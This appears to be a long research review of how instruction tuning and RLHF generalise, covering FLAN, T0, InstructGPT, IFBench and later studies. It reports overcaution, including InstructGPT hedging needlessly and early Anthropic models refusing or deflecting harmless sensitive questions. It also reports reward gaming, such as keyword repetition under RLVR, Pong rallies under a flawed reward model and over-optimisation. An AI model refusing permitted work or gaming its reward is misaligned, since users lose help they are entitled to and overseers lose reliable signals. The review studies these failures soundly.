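FLAN generally performed better when it was trained on more kinds of task. The researchers held out three kinds for testing and increased the number used in training from one to seven. The average score on the held-out tasks rose at each step except when they added sentiment analysis, and it had not levelled off at seven. Training on four datasets of each kind instead of one improved performance by almost 10%.

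T0's results are less regular. The researchers write that the median score rose on all five inference datasets when they increased the training collection from 39 to 49 datasets, but their full table of results shows it falling from 81.2 to 65.0 on RTE and from 78.6 to 71.4 on CB. With 55 datasets, all five scores were higher than with 39.

Later projects were much larger. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Zeroprompt*, trained on 1,000 tasks and concluded that adding tasks can be an efficient alternative to making the model larger. Chung and colleagues (2022) applied instruction tuning to the 540-billion-parameter PaLM model and included chain-of-thought tasks. The resulting model had the best zero-shot and few-shot performance of its time, according to *Exploring the Benefits of Training Expert Language Models over Instruction Tuning* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023).

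The FLAN and T0 studies found different effects from varying the wording of instructions. Increasing FLAN's templates from one to ten per dataset made almost no difference. For T0, increasing the templates from one to an average of 5.7 per dataset raised the median score on eight of 11 held-out datasets, and adding the reversed tasks raised it on nine. Sanh and colleagues suggest that their volunteers' prompts were more varied in length and style than FLAN's. Even so, a single template per dataset produced much of T0's gain, raising its RTE score from 51.8 to 79.2.

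The two papers also report different effects of model size. Instruction tuning improved FLAN's held-out scores at 68 and 137 billion parameters but lowered them at 8 billion and below. Wei and colleagues thought that learning roughly 40 tasks might use up a small model's capacity. Yet the 11-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of T0 both improved on their starting models. Sanh and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from T5's architecture, its pretraining on filling in missing words, and, again, their more varied prompts, but they did not test these explanations. The smaller T0 improved unevenly and still scored close to chance on ANLI and Winogrande.

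### How new the held-out tasks were

Whether a task counts as new depends on which tasks are judged to be alike. Two sentences that paraphrase each other also imply each other, so training on paraphrase detection might help a model with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. Wei and colleagues removed paraphrase datasets from training when they tested inference. Sanh and colleagues kept them, arguing that almost none of the inference examples they checked were paraphrases and that earlier work had found such training harmful.

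Jang and colleagues provide a stronger reason to doubt that broad training produces broad ability. They trained 296 versions of the 3-billion-parameter T5, each on one dataset with one template from T0's collection. Seven of them beat the 3-billion-parameter T0 on average over the 11 held-out datasets. The best had trained only on Cosmos QA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, and averaged 54.6% against T0's 51.4%.

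However, the single-task model's lead came entirely from the three sentence-completion datasets. On the other eight, it averaged 46.3%, against 47.3% for T0. The researchers also chose it from 296 candidates because it did best on these tests. On 13 further tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of unusual tests, it led by only 1.3 points. The result therefore reflects the choice of tests more than the value of training on many tasks. Cosmos QA involves choosing a plausible answer about an everyday situation, which is similar to choosing a plausible end to a story, and T0 was trained on Cosmos QA too. FLAN's grouping excluded Cosmos QA from training when the test was StoryCloze, and FLAN still improved from 79.5% to 92.2%, so this similarity cannot explain the whole effect.

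*Not All Tasks Are Born Equal* reports that training on a few key tasks, mostly question answering, worked better than training on all the training tasks, and that removing those key tasks substantially hurt performance. Many held-out tasks can be phrased as questions about a text, so skill at answering questions may be part of what transferred.

In *Guess the Instruction!*, Ye and colleagues (2023) observed that instruction-tuned models still struggled with unseen tasks whose answer labels were new to them. They trained a model to produce the instruction from the input and the answer, then chose the answer that made the instruction most likely. On tasks with unseen labels, this beat T0 by up to 20 points.

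### Familiar and unfamiliar output constraints

By 2025, most developers were training their models to follow instructions, and IFEval was a popular test of this skill. It adds constraints to ordinary requests, such as a maximum number of sentences, and short programs check whether the answer meets them. IFEval has only 25 types of constraint, and some models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80%.

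Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that models had learned those 25 types rather than how to follow constraints in general. Their benchmark, IFBench, has 300 prompts with 58 new types of constraint, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%.

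The researchers attribute the drop to overfitting on IFEval, but they also chose the new constraints to be challenging, so even a model that had not overfitted would score lower on IFBench. Their training experiments are better evidence because they compare models on the same test.

For these experiments they wrote another 29 types of constraint, combined them with IFEval's, and attached up to six to each training prompt. They then trained the models with RLVR, giving a reward for each constraint that the checking program found satisfied. The table shows the percentages before and after. Tülu 3 had already been through SFT and DPO. The last two rows are base models, which the researchers could not score before training because they had no chat format.

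| Starting model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B base | n/a | 87.8 | n/a | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | n/a | 88.2 | n/a | 54.1 |

None of IFBench's constraints were in the training data, so the gains on IFBench show generalisation to new constraints. The base models did best on it, perhaps because the researchers also had them reason before answering.

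Variety in training helped in several ways. Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training with up to three, although no test prompt had more than three. A model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than a model trained on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the matching range, and often better. Leaving all length or keyword constraints out of training hurt IFEval scores most, while leaving out those on capital letters or format made little difference, so skill at one kind of constraint transferred only partly to others.

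Pyatkin and colleagues also compared RLVR with DPO, using the same prompts and checking programs. Starting from Tülu 3 after its earlier DPO stage, RLVR scored 89.7% on IFEval and DPO scored 79.7%. On IFBench, the scores were 30.6% and 29.3%. RLVR's advantage in this comparison was much larger on the familiar constraints in IFEval than on the unfamiliar ones in IFBench.

### IFBench in 2026

Scores have risen a lot since then. In May 2026, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026) reported 82.9% for xAI's Grok 4.20, 78.0% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview and 75.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The leading Claude models scored between 54% and 59%, although Claude Opus 4.7 was close to the top of a broader index of ability. In a later version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, Grok 4.3 ranks first with 83.3%.

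Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis, the firm that runs these tests, told Ai2 that training for coding or tool use rarely improves a model's ability to follow complex instructions as a by-product. The large differences between developers fit that explanation, but they also make the scores harder to interpret as evidence of generalisation. The 58 constraints and their checking programs have been public since 2025, so a developer could train on them or on close imitations, and a high score in 2026 may partly reflect that training.

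Researchers were still using IFBench as a harder companion to IFEval in August 2026, for example in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026). Newer benchmarks cover other aspects of instruction following. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) uses MulDimIF, which has 1,200 prompts at four levels of difficulty. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) introduces VIFBench, whose 820 items test methods for checking answers rather than the models that write them.

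### What the missing preferences would have added

T0 and FLAN show that instruction tuning can make a model more reliable on kinds of task left out of the tuning, without human preference judgements. People wrote the templates and many of the correct answers, but nobody had to say which of two answers was better. A study that credits RLHF with generalisation to new tasks therefore needs to compare RLHF with instruction tuning as well as with the base model.

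The held-out tests mostly had short answers that were either right or wrong, but users often make requests with no single correct answer. On such requests, people later preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of models trained on the T0 and FLAN data.

Pyatkin and colleagues found a similar limit in RLVR. One of their models, asked to solve a word problem about a flower shop using certain keywords, repeated the keywords over and over instead of solving it. Tülu 3's score on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges answers to open-ended requests, fell from 33.5 to 21.3 after RLVR. The researchers then added a reward model trained on preferences. An answer that met a constraint earned an extra point if the reward model scored it above roughly the average, and lost half a point otherwise. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the model scored only 30% on IFBench, compared with 44.6%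 when the reward came from the checking programs alone. In this experiment, the preference signal restored the general quality of the answers but removed most of the gain on unfamiliar constraints.

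## InstructGPT: human feedback on many kinds of request

Researchers trained machines on human comparisons before they applied the method to language models. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and for many tasks people can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. They trained a reward model on these choices and used its scores to train the program that controlled the robot or played the game.

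On the simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons gave nearly the same results as training on the true reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. People judged under 1% of what the programs did, so the reward model had to generalise to the rest. It generalised badly when all the comparisons came from the start of training, because the program's behaviour later changed and led to situations unlike those in the early clips. The reward model then captured only part of the true reward. In the video game Pong, for example, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long rallies.

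*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added expert demonstrations to human preference comparisons. The method outperformed imitating the experts in seven of nine games. InstructGPT later used both demonstrations and comparisons.

### One text task

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied RLHF to summaries of Reddit posts. They began with SFT on summaries by the posts' writers, then trained a reward model on about 64,000 comparisons between summaries. Judges preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to those of the posts' writers 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times larger. The RLHF models wrote longer summaries, and length explained about a third of the difference in preference between RLHF and SFT at 6.7 billion parameters.

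The improvement carried over to a new domain, news articles, where the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model did much better than the SFT model trained on Reddit posts and almost as well as a model of the same size fine-tuned on news summaries. The reward model, which was trained only on Reddit comparisons, matched people's choices between news summaries 66.5% of the time, almost as often as people agreed with each other (66.9%).

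But the RLHF model had better data than the SFT model. The SFT model imitated what Reddit users had written, while the RLHF model also drew on thousands of hours of work by trained judges. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations. Their experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of better human data, and InstructGPT has the same problem.

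### InstructGPT's prompts and training

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues replaced the single task with the many kinds of request that OpenAI's customers typed into the Playground, a web page for trying out its models. Of these requests, 45.6% asked for a piece of writing, such as a story about a bear at the beach. Another 12.4% were general questions, 11.2% asked for ideas and only 4.2% asked for summaries. More than 96% of the data was in English.

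Customers rarely gave GPT-3 direct instructions, so OpenAI's contractors had to write the first prompts themselves. Customers' prompts became plentiful once OpenAI had released an early InstructGPT model. As a result, the three training stages used very different mixtures:

| Stage | Prompts by contractors | Prompts by customers | What the contractors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
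| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of four to nine answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, because a ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. OpenAI trained one reward model with 6 billion parameters and used it to train InstructGPT models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. It trained them with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model. For the largest model, reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

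### What the contractors preferred

In the main test, contractors compared answers to customers' prompts and preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. A few-shot prompt made GPT-3 better at following instructions, but contractors still preferred InstructGPT's answers 71% of the time. To find that prompt, two researchers each experimented for an hour, and they used the one the reward model scored highest.

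The contractors even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The small model was better at giving customers the kind of answer they had asked for, which a base model often fails to do even when it has the necessary knowledge. But it was not more capable in general. With examples in the prompt, it scored 55.9% on HellaSwag, which tests continuing a description, against 79.1% for the large GPT-3. It also translated French much less accurately.

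InstructGPT also invented facts less often. On tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT added other information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on the T0 and FLAN collections of public datasets rewritten as instructions. InstructGPT won 73.4% of comparisons with the researchers' own SFT model, while the FLAN version won 29.8% and the T0 version 26.8%. They attributed much of the difference to the kinds of task in the data. Classification and question answering, which are common in public datasets because they are easy to score, made up only about 18% of customers' requests. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

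### New customers and new judges

Ouyang and colleagues measured how well InstructGPT generalised to new customers by splitting the data so that no customer's prompts were in both training and test. The model therefore could not do well just by learning one customer's repeated requests. But the test prompts came from the same web page as the training prompts and mostly asked for the same kinds of thing, so the test was largely in-distribution. Results were similar on a second set of prompts, which customers had written for GPT-3. This set was somewhat further from the training data because it contained fewer direct instructions.

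The researchers also tested generalisation to new judges by hiring contractors who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test that the original group had to pass. The new contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original ones. The reward models also lost little accuracy when predicting the preferences of contractors outside their training data. Their accuracy on contractors in the training data was 72.4%, which may be close to the limit because the original contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

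Both groups came from the same two hiring companies. In a survey of 19 contractors, three-quarters were under 35, and Filipinos, Bangladeshis and Americans made up about 60%. Ouyang and colleagues called the experiment preliminary. It suggests that InstructGPT learned more than the tastes of a few individuals, but it is weak evidence of how readers from other backgrounds would judge its answers.

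### Code and other languages

Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT could follow instructions in languages other than English and answer questions about code, although both were rare in its fine-tuning data. This is the best-known evidence of broad generalisation, but also the weakest, because they did not measure either ability. They published only a few examples, and they chose the prompts to illustrate the behaviour.

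One prompt was a request in French for a story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced more story prompts in French, while InstructGPT wrote the story. Given a similar request in Swedish, InstructGPT wrote the story mostly in English. Another prompt was a question about the purpose of a list in a short program. GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, although it answered the question in about half of its attempts. InstructGPT gave an explanation that was not quite correct.

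The examples show a model following instructions in areas where it had received little feedback. They do not show that RLHF taught the model French or programming, since GPT-3 could already write French and code. The fine-tuning data also included some French, since a small number of prompts were in at least 20 languages other than English.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) measured how RLHF generalises to code. They fine-tuned models on Python code and then applied RLHF using conversations that contained very little code. They tested the models on HumanEval, which gives a model the description of a function and runs the code it writes. RLHF made small models worse at this test and large ones better. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, solved a greater share of the problems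 after RLHF, whether it had one attempt or 100.

This is evidence that feedback on ordinary conversation can help with programming. But the gain was modest, and the same base model did slightly better when the researchers put a couple of code examples in its prompt. The feedback probably made the model better at following instructions in general, without adding programming skill.

### Habits that spread too far

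Some behaviour generalised in unwanted ways. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately and listed the factors involved, even though the answer is obvious. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the model had learned this caution because they had instructed contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty.

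InstructGPT's learned tendency to follow instructions also generalised to harmful requests. When the prompt asked for respectful text, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for offensive text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. During training, the contractors had prioritised helpfulness to the user.

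Bai and colleagues had the opposite problem because they also trained their models to avoid harm. Many of their early models gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed slight displeasure. The models could easily score well on harmful prompts by refusing or deflecting, and they had learned to do this more thoroughly than they had learned to be helpful.

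### The alignment tax

RLHF made InstructGPT worse at some tasks that GPT-3 could already do, a decline that researchers call the alignment tax. The table shows results for the 175-billion-parameter models with examples in the prompt. The French score is BLEU, and the other scores are out of 100.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (continuing a description) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
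| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

To reduce these losses, Ouyang and colleagues changed the training objective:

objective = reward − KL penalty + γ × average log probability of pretraining text

The last term rewards the model for still predicting the kind of text GPT-3 was trained on. The coefficient γ sets the term's weight, and a value of 27.8 worked well at all three model sizes. Training used eight pieces of pretraining text for every rollout. The final InstructGPT models were trained with this term, which made little difference to the contractors' preferences.

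A stronger KL penalty worked less well. Even at 100 times its usual strength, it did not recover the lost scores, and it greatly reduced the reward. This is probably because the penalty only compares answers to customers' prompts, so it does little to protect skills those prompts seldom use, such as translating French. Pretraining text covers a much wider range.

The updates removed only part of the alignment tax, and reinforcement learning was not its only cause. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, the SFT model 15.8 and the final InstructGPT 15.2, so most of the loss came from training on demonstrations.

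*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found a marked alignment tax, or loss of earlier abilities, in OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. Of the many methods it compared, averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF gave the best trade-off between keeping those abilities and gaining from the feedback.

### Model size and benchmark scores

The tax may depend on model size. Bai and colleagues applied RLHF to models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and tested them on general knowledge, science questions, common sense and predicting the ends of passages. With no examples in the prompt, RLHF lowered the average score of the small models and raised that of the two largest (about 13 and 52 billion parameters). With examples, the two largest scored about the same as before RLHF. However, RLHF did not improve the large models' scores on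 general knowledge questions from TriviaQA.

Bai and colleagues cited earlier evidence that larger models forget less during fine-tuning. They also noted that the small models may have done worse partly because their feedback was less reliable. Nearly all the comparisons involved answers from 52-billion-parameter models, so the reward model had been trained on few answers like those that small models write.

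These results seem to conflict with the losses of the much larger InstructGPT, perhaps partly because the two studies mostly used different tests. InstructGPT lost most on translation and on finding answers in a passage, which Bai and colleagues did not test. They also listed the possible answers in their multiple-choice prompts, a format that tends to help large models and hurt small ones. On HellaSwag, which both studies used, RLHF without pretraining updates lowered the score of the largest GPT-3 but raised the scores of Anthropic's large models.

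### Prompts, demonstrations or reinforcement learning

InstructGPT differed from GPT-3 in several ways, so its success does not show that RLHF caused all of the improvement. The SFT models help to separate the causes. OpenAI's SFT model and the T0 and FLAN versions of GPT-3 all started from the same base model and learned by imitation. The T0 and FLAN versions each trained on about a million examples and OpenAI's SFT model on some 13,000 prompts, yet the contractors preferred OpenAI's SFT model roughly 70% of the time. None of these models used reinforcement learning, so the difference must come mainly from the data. Both the prompts and the style of the answers differed, and the comparison does not show which mattered more.

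Human preferences played a small part even in the SFT models, because Ouyang and colleagues used the reward model to decide which version of each one to keep. Otherwise, the SFT models learned only from example answers.

The RLHF model's 73.4% win rate over the SFT model may partly reflect differences in training other than reinforcement learning itself. The test used prompts from customers, as did the whole reinforcement learning stage, but only 11% of the SFT prompts came from customers. The RLHF model therefore had far more training on the kind of request in the test. Reinforcement learning also started from a model that had gone through the demonstrations twice, with some pretraining text mixed in, whereas the SFT model in the comparison had gone through them 16 times.

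The SFT model may also have learned to write shorter answers than customers wanted, because the contractors' answers to their own prompts averaged only 38 tokens. A fairer test would compare RLHF with SFT on good answers to the same 31,000 customer prompts. Those answers would have been expensive to write, which is a practical argument for RLHF even if SFT on them would have worked equally well.

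Results on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that often invite a false but popular answer, suggest that reinforcement learning improved on SFT alone. An automatic scorer classified 25% of GPT-3's answers as both true and informative, compared with 27% for the SFT model and 75% for the RLHF model without pretraining updates. But Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the automatic scores overstated the gains from RLHF. Human ratings showed a significant but smaller improvement.

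Developers can also use human judgements without reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning a model on those of its own answers that people rate highly. According to Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on such answers and on human demonstrations, and first used PPO in this series for its successor, text-davinci-003. The large gains that text-davinci-002 showed from "Let's think step by step" in prompting experiments, and its tendency to follow reversed labels, are therefore not evidence about reinforcement learning from human feedback.

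### New skills or a narrower choice of answers

Bai and colleagues asked whether RLHF teaches a model new skills or makes it concentrate on some of the behaviour it already has. They found that, for much of training, the reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, which might help to answer this question.

Small changes to a model would produce this pattern. If training changes the model's answer probabilities by a small amount d, the reward changes roughly in proportion to d, but the KL divergence grows in proportion to d². The change in reward is therefore roughly proportional to √KL, so doubling it takes about four times the KL divergence.

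A similar relationship appears when a developer samples many answers from an unchanged model and keeps those that the reward model scores highest. That procedure cannot add a skill, because every answer comes from the original model. Bai and colleagues suggested that RLHF might be doing much the same thing while the pattern holds, and that a departure from it could be a sign of new behaviour. This was a conjecture, and the pattern alone cannot prove it, because a small change in probabilities could also be the start of a new skill.

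## RLHF and supervised fine-tuning on unfamiliar inputs

Most of InstructGPT's test prompts resembled its training prompts, so they give little evidence about how RLHF affects performance on unfamiliar inputs. Kirk and colleagues tested this directly by comparing SFT and RLHF versions of the same base model, Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, on inputs that resembled the training data and on inputs that did not.

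### Three ways to produce an answer

The researchers trained the RLHF model with PPO, as OpenAI had done for InstructGPT. They also tested a third method, best-of-16, which added no training. The SFT model wrote 16 answers, the reward model scored them, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring one. Best-of-16 uses human preferences without reinforcement learning, which helps to separate the effects of the two. It takes a lot of computation to run, because the model has to write 16 answers for each one kept.

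For summarisation, the researchers trained models on Reddit posts and tested them on other Reddit posts and on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. For instruction following, they used models from AlpacaFarm, a research project on learning from human feedback. One unfamiliar test was AlpacaEval, a collection of instructions from several public datasets. The other used instructions with several steps, such as sorting five emotions into two categories and explaining each choice. Scores are the percentage of answers that GPT-4 preferred to a reference answer.

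| Familiar test | Unfamiliar test | Scores, best to worst | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | News articles | Best-of-16, RLHF, SFT | Similar for all three |
| Instructions like those in training | AlpacaEval | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Similar for all three |
| Instructions like those in training | Multi-step instructions | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Much smaller for RLHF than for SFT |

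RLHF scored higher than SFT on every test. On news and AlpacaEval, its score fell about as much as SFT's when the inputs changed, so most of its lead there already existed on familiar inputs. RLHF's score fell much less than SFT's only on the multi-step instructions. When GPT-4 compared the models' answers directly, RLHF's win rate over SFT was about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than on the familiar instructions, which suggests a small benefit that the drops in score did not show.

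Kirk and colleagues suggested that the advantage of RLHF may grow as inputs become less like the training data, but two sets of instructions are weak evidence for a trend. News articles are also very different from Reddit posts, and RLHF's generalisation gap there was no smaller than that of supervised fine-tuning.

The result for news also depends on the judge. In a check on 25 articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model's summary to the reference six times and the SFT model's twice. Human judges preferred each model's summaries to the references 30% of the time. The sample is too small to show that the two models were equally good, but the human judgements don't support RLHF's lead on news.

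### What the reward model contributed

Best-of-16 can fail on unfamiliar inputs because the SFT model writes 16 poor answers or because the reward model chooses badly among them. If both models got worse on news, the performance of best-of-16 should drop more than that of SFT alone, but best-of-16 and SFT had the same generalisation gap.

The reward model predicted people's choices between Reddit summaries 75.8% of the time and between news summaries 71.6% of the time. Part of this small drop probably came from the human judgements, since people agreed with each other about 70% of the time on Reddit summaries and 66% on news. If each person independently picks the better summary with probability q, two people agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which gives a q of about 0.82 for Reddit and 0.78 for news. Under this assumption, even a perfect reward model would match individual choices about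 3 percentage points less often on news, which is close to the measured drop of 4.2 points.

The reward model therefore transferred well, and the weaker news summaries were due to the SFT model that wrote the candidates. Best-of-16 also beat RLHF at summarisation, so learning from human preferences was enough to improve on SFT for that task without reinforcement learning. RLHF did better than best-of-16 at instruction following, but the researchers did not investigate why.

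They repeated the summarisation experiment with Meta's OPT models in five sizes, from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. This time they split the Reddit data, for example by training on short posts and testing on long ones. At the largest size, best-of-N sampling again did best and SFT worst, and the RLHF models' generalisation gap tended to shrink as the models grew. They scored the summaries with another reward model trained on the same kind of human comparisons, which may have favoured the two methods that used a reward model.

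### The same test on newer models

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, repeated the Reddit-to-news test with two newer open models. They added DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. The table shows how often GPT-5-nano preferred Llama-3.1-8B's summaries to human-written ones. All the training data came from Reddit.

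| Training | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45.0 | 16.0 | 29.0 |
| SFT | 59.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | 31.8 |
| SFT, then RLHF with PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 | −15.4 |
| SFT, then RLHF with GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 3.8 |

All three preference methods beat SFT on news by more than 20 points and scored within 2 points of each other. However, the gaps between their Reddit and news scores differed by up to 47 points. PPO appears to generalise best by this measure, but only because it made the model much worse at summarising Reddit posts. Karouzos and colleagues attributed this partly to unstable training that made the model forget what SFT had taught it.

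The benefit was much smaller for OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its score on news was about 39% after SFT, 42% after PPO and 43% after GRPO. The gap was slightly larger after both reinforcement learning methods than after SFT, so these results support the claim that RLHF raises scores on unfamiliar inputs but not that it narrows the gap.

Better SFT data could replace much of the preference training. When SFT included both Reddit and news summaries, Llama scored 57.3% on news, nearly matching the result of preference training on Reddit alone. Similarly, *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) found that SFT on a carefully mixed dataset can generalise better than reinforcement learning with the same number of rollouts.

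In a safety test, Karouzos and colleagues trained Llama on requests about cybercrime and tested it on requests about violence. GRPO raised the share of safe answers from 32.9% to only 39.5%, about as much as SFT did. With preference data on requests about violence, labelled with the help of a larger model, GRPO reached 95.6%. Having feedback on the right kind of request mattered far more than the choice between SFT and reinforcement learning.

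The judge could also give high scores to models that had failed to adapt to a new topic. Models trained on answers from an engineering forum seemed to do just as well on cooking questions, but some of their answers treated cooking as an engineering problem. When the researchers told the judge to penalise this, the scores of both the SFT and DPO models fell by 3 to 4 points.

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, also tested LLaMA 7B and scored factual accuracy separately from other qualities. SFT and the preference methods were similar on familiar instructions, but SFT generalised worst to unfamiliar ones. DPO and a related method, KTO, did best, and neither uses reinforcement learning. None of these comparisons involved a model with more than 8 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the much larger models most people use.

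### Less varied answers

Kirk and colleagues also found a cost. They sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and measured how much the summaries differed in three ways:

- **Wording:** the proportion of runs of one to five words that are distinct, with a correction for length.
- **Content:** one minus the average similarity between summaries, after a model called Sentence-BERT has turned each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
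- **Logic:** how often sentences from different summaries contradict each other rather than imply each other.

For LLaMA, RLHF greatly reduced variety in wording and content but not in logic. The results for the largest OPT model show how severe the loss could be:

| What the researchers compared | SFT | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of 16 summaries of one post | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Content of 16 summaries of one post | 0.45 | 0.06 |
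| Wording of summaries of different posts | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Content of summaries of different posts | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Sixteen identical summaries would score about 0.06 for variety of wording, so the RLHF model was writing nearly the same summary each time for the same post, though it still wrote different summaries for different posts. For LLaMA and most of the smaller OPT models, RLHF also slightly reduced variety between posts. The researchers saw this as evidence of mode collapse, in which a model drifts towards one style whatever the input, but this evidence is much weaker than that for repetition on a single post.

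Repetition across outputs hardly matters to someone who wants one good summary, but it matters more to a writer who wants ten story ideas or a developer who samples many attempts and keeps the best. The researchers found no meaningful loss of variety in instruction following, but their measures are suited to short texts, and the RLHF models wrote longer answers.

### Why variety falls

The RLHF objective itself favours repetition. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derived the best possible model for a prompt with two possible answers:

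probability of an answer ∝ its probability before RLHF × p^(1/β)

Here p is the share of people who prefer that answer, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose the SFT model gives two summaries equally often and 60% of people prefer the first, a ratio of 1.5 to 1. With β at 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used, the optimal policy gives the first summary 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, times as often as the second, even though 40% of people prefer the second.

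With β at 1, the same formula gives 60% and 40%, so a stronger penalty should restore variety. But when Kirk and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 1, stronger penalties made summaries of the same post less varied and generally worse. They had no explanation for this. The formula describes the best possible model, and PPO may have stopped far from it. The test also covered only one base model and one task. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) proved in a simplified setting that the penalty preserves some variety if the starting model is reasonably capable, but reduces training accuracy.

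Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, studied how a training update that makes a token more likely in one context also changes the model's predictions in other contexts, especially where its internal features are similar. In two models with about 3 billion parameters, features from unrelated texts were often similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in one and 0.66 in the other (1 means that they point in the same direction). Tomihari proved that when features never point in opposing directions, one part of the update raises the rewarded token more than any other, whatever the context. The model sampled that token itself, so it was probably a likely choice already. Rewarding it makes the model more confident, and less likely choices become rarer.

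To test this, Tomihari trained Pythia-2.8B, an open model, with GRPO and an existing reward model. The probabilities for the first token of an answer became steadily more concentrated, and the answers became more alike in meaning and style. The trained model's advantage over the SFT model also shrank when the comparison used each model's best answer from many attempts. Part of the improvement was therefore elicitation, since training had made the model more likely to give good answers that the SFT model could already write.

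The proof does not cover the whole update, and the increase in confidence depends on a positive reward. GRPO gives a negative value to answers that score below their group's average, so the theory explains only part of what happens in training.

Other causes may add to the effect. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward is enough to make a model concentrate on a few answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that people tend to prefer conventional answers even when the alternatives are equally correct. If so, a reward model that predicted people's choices perfectly would still reduce variety.

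### When the reward model is wrong

RLHF can raise the reward model's score while making the answers worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. Suppose a reward model slightly overrates confident language. This does little harm while the language model's answers resemble the ones people compared to train the reward model. But as training continues, the answers may become more confident rather than more accurate, because confident wording can be an easier way to raise the score. Best-of-16 limits the problem because every answer still comes from the SFT model.

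Unfamiliar prompts can cause the same trouble from the start of training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a paper on a family of reasoning models, reports that RLHF often became unstable or collapsed when prompts were unlike the reward model's training data. The team therefore used only prompts from the reward model's dataset and left out mathematics and competitive programming. In early experiments, keeping the mathematics prompts had lowered the score on AIME25, a mathematics test, by 2%. Larger reward models, such as one with 72 billion parameters, handled unfamiliar answers better.

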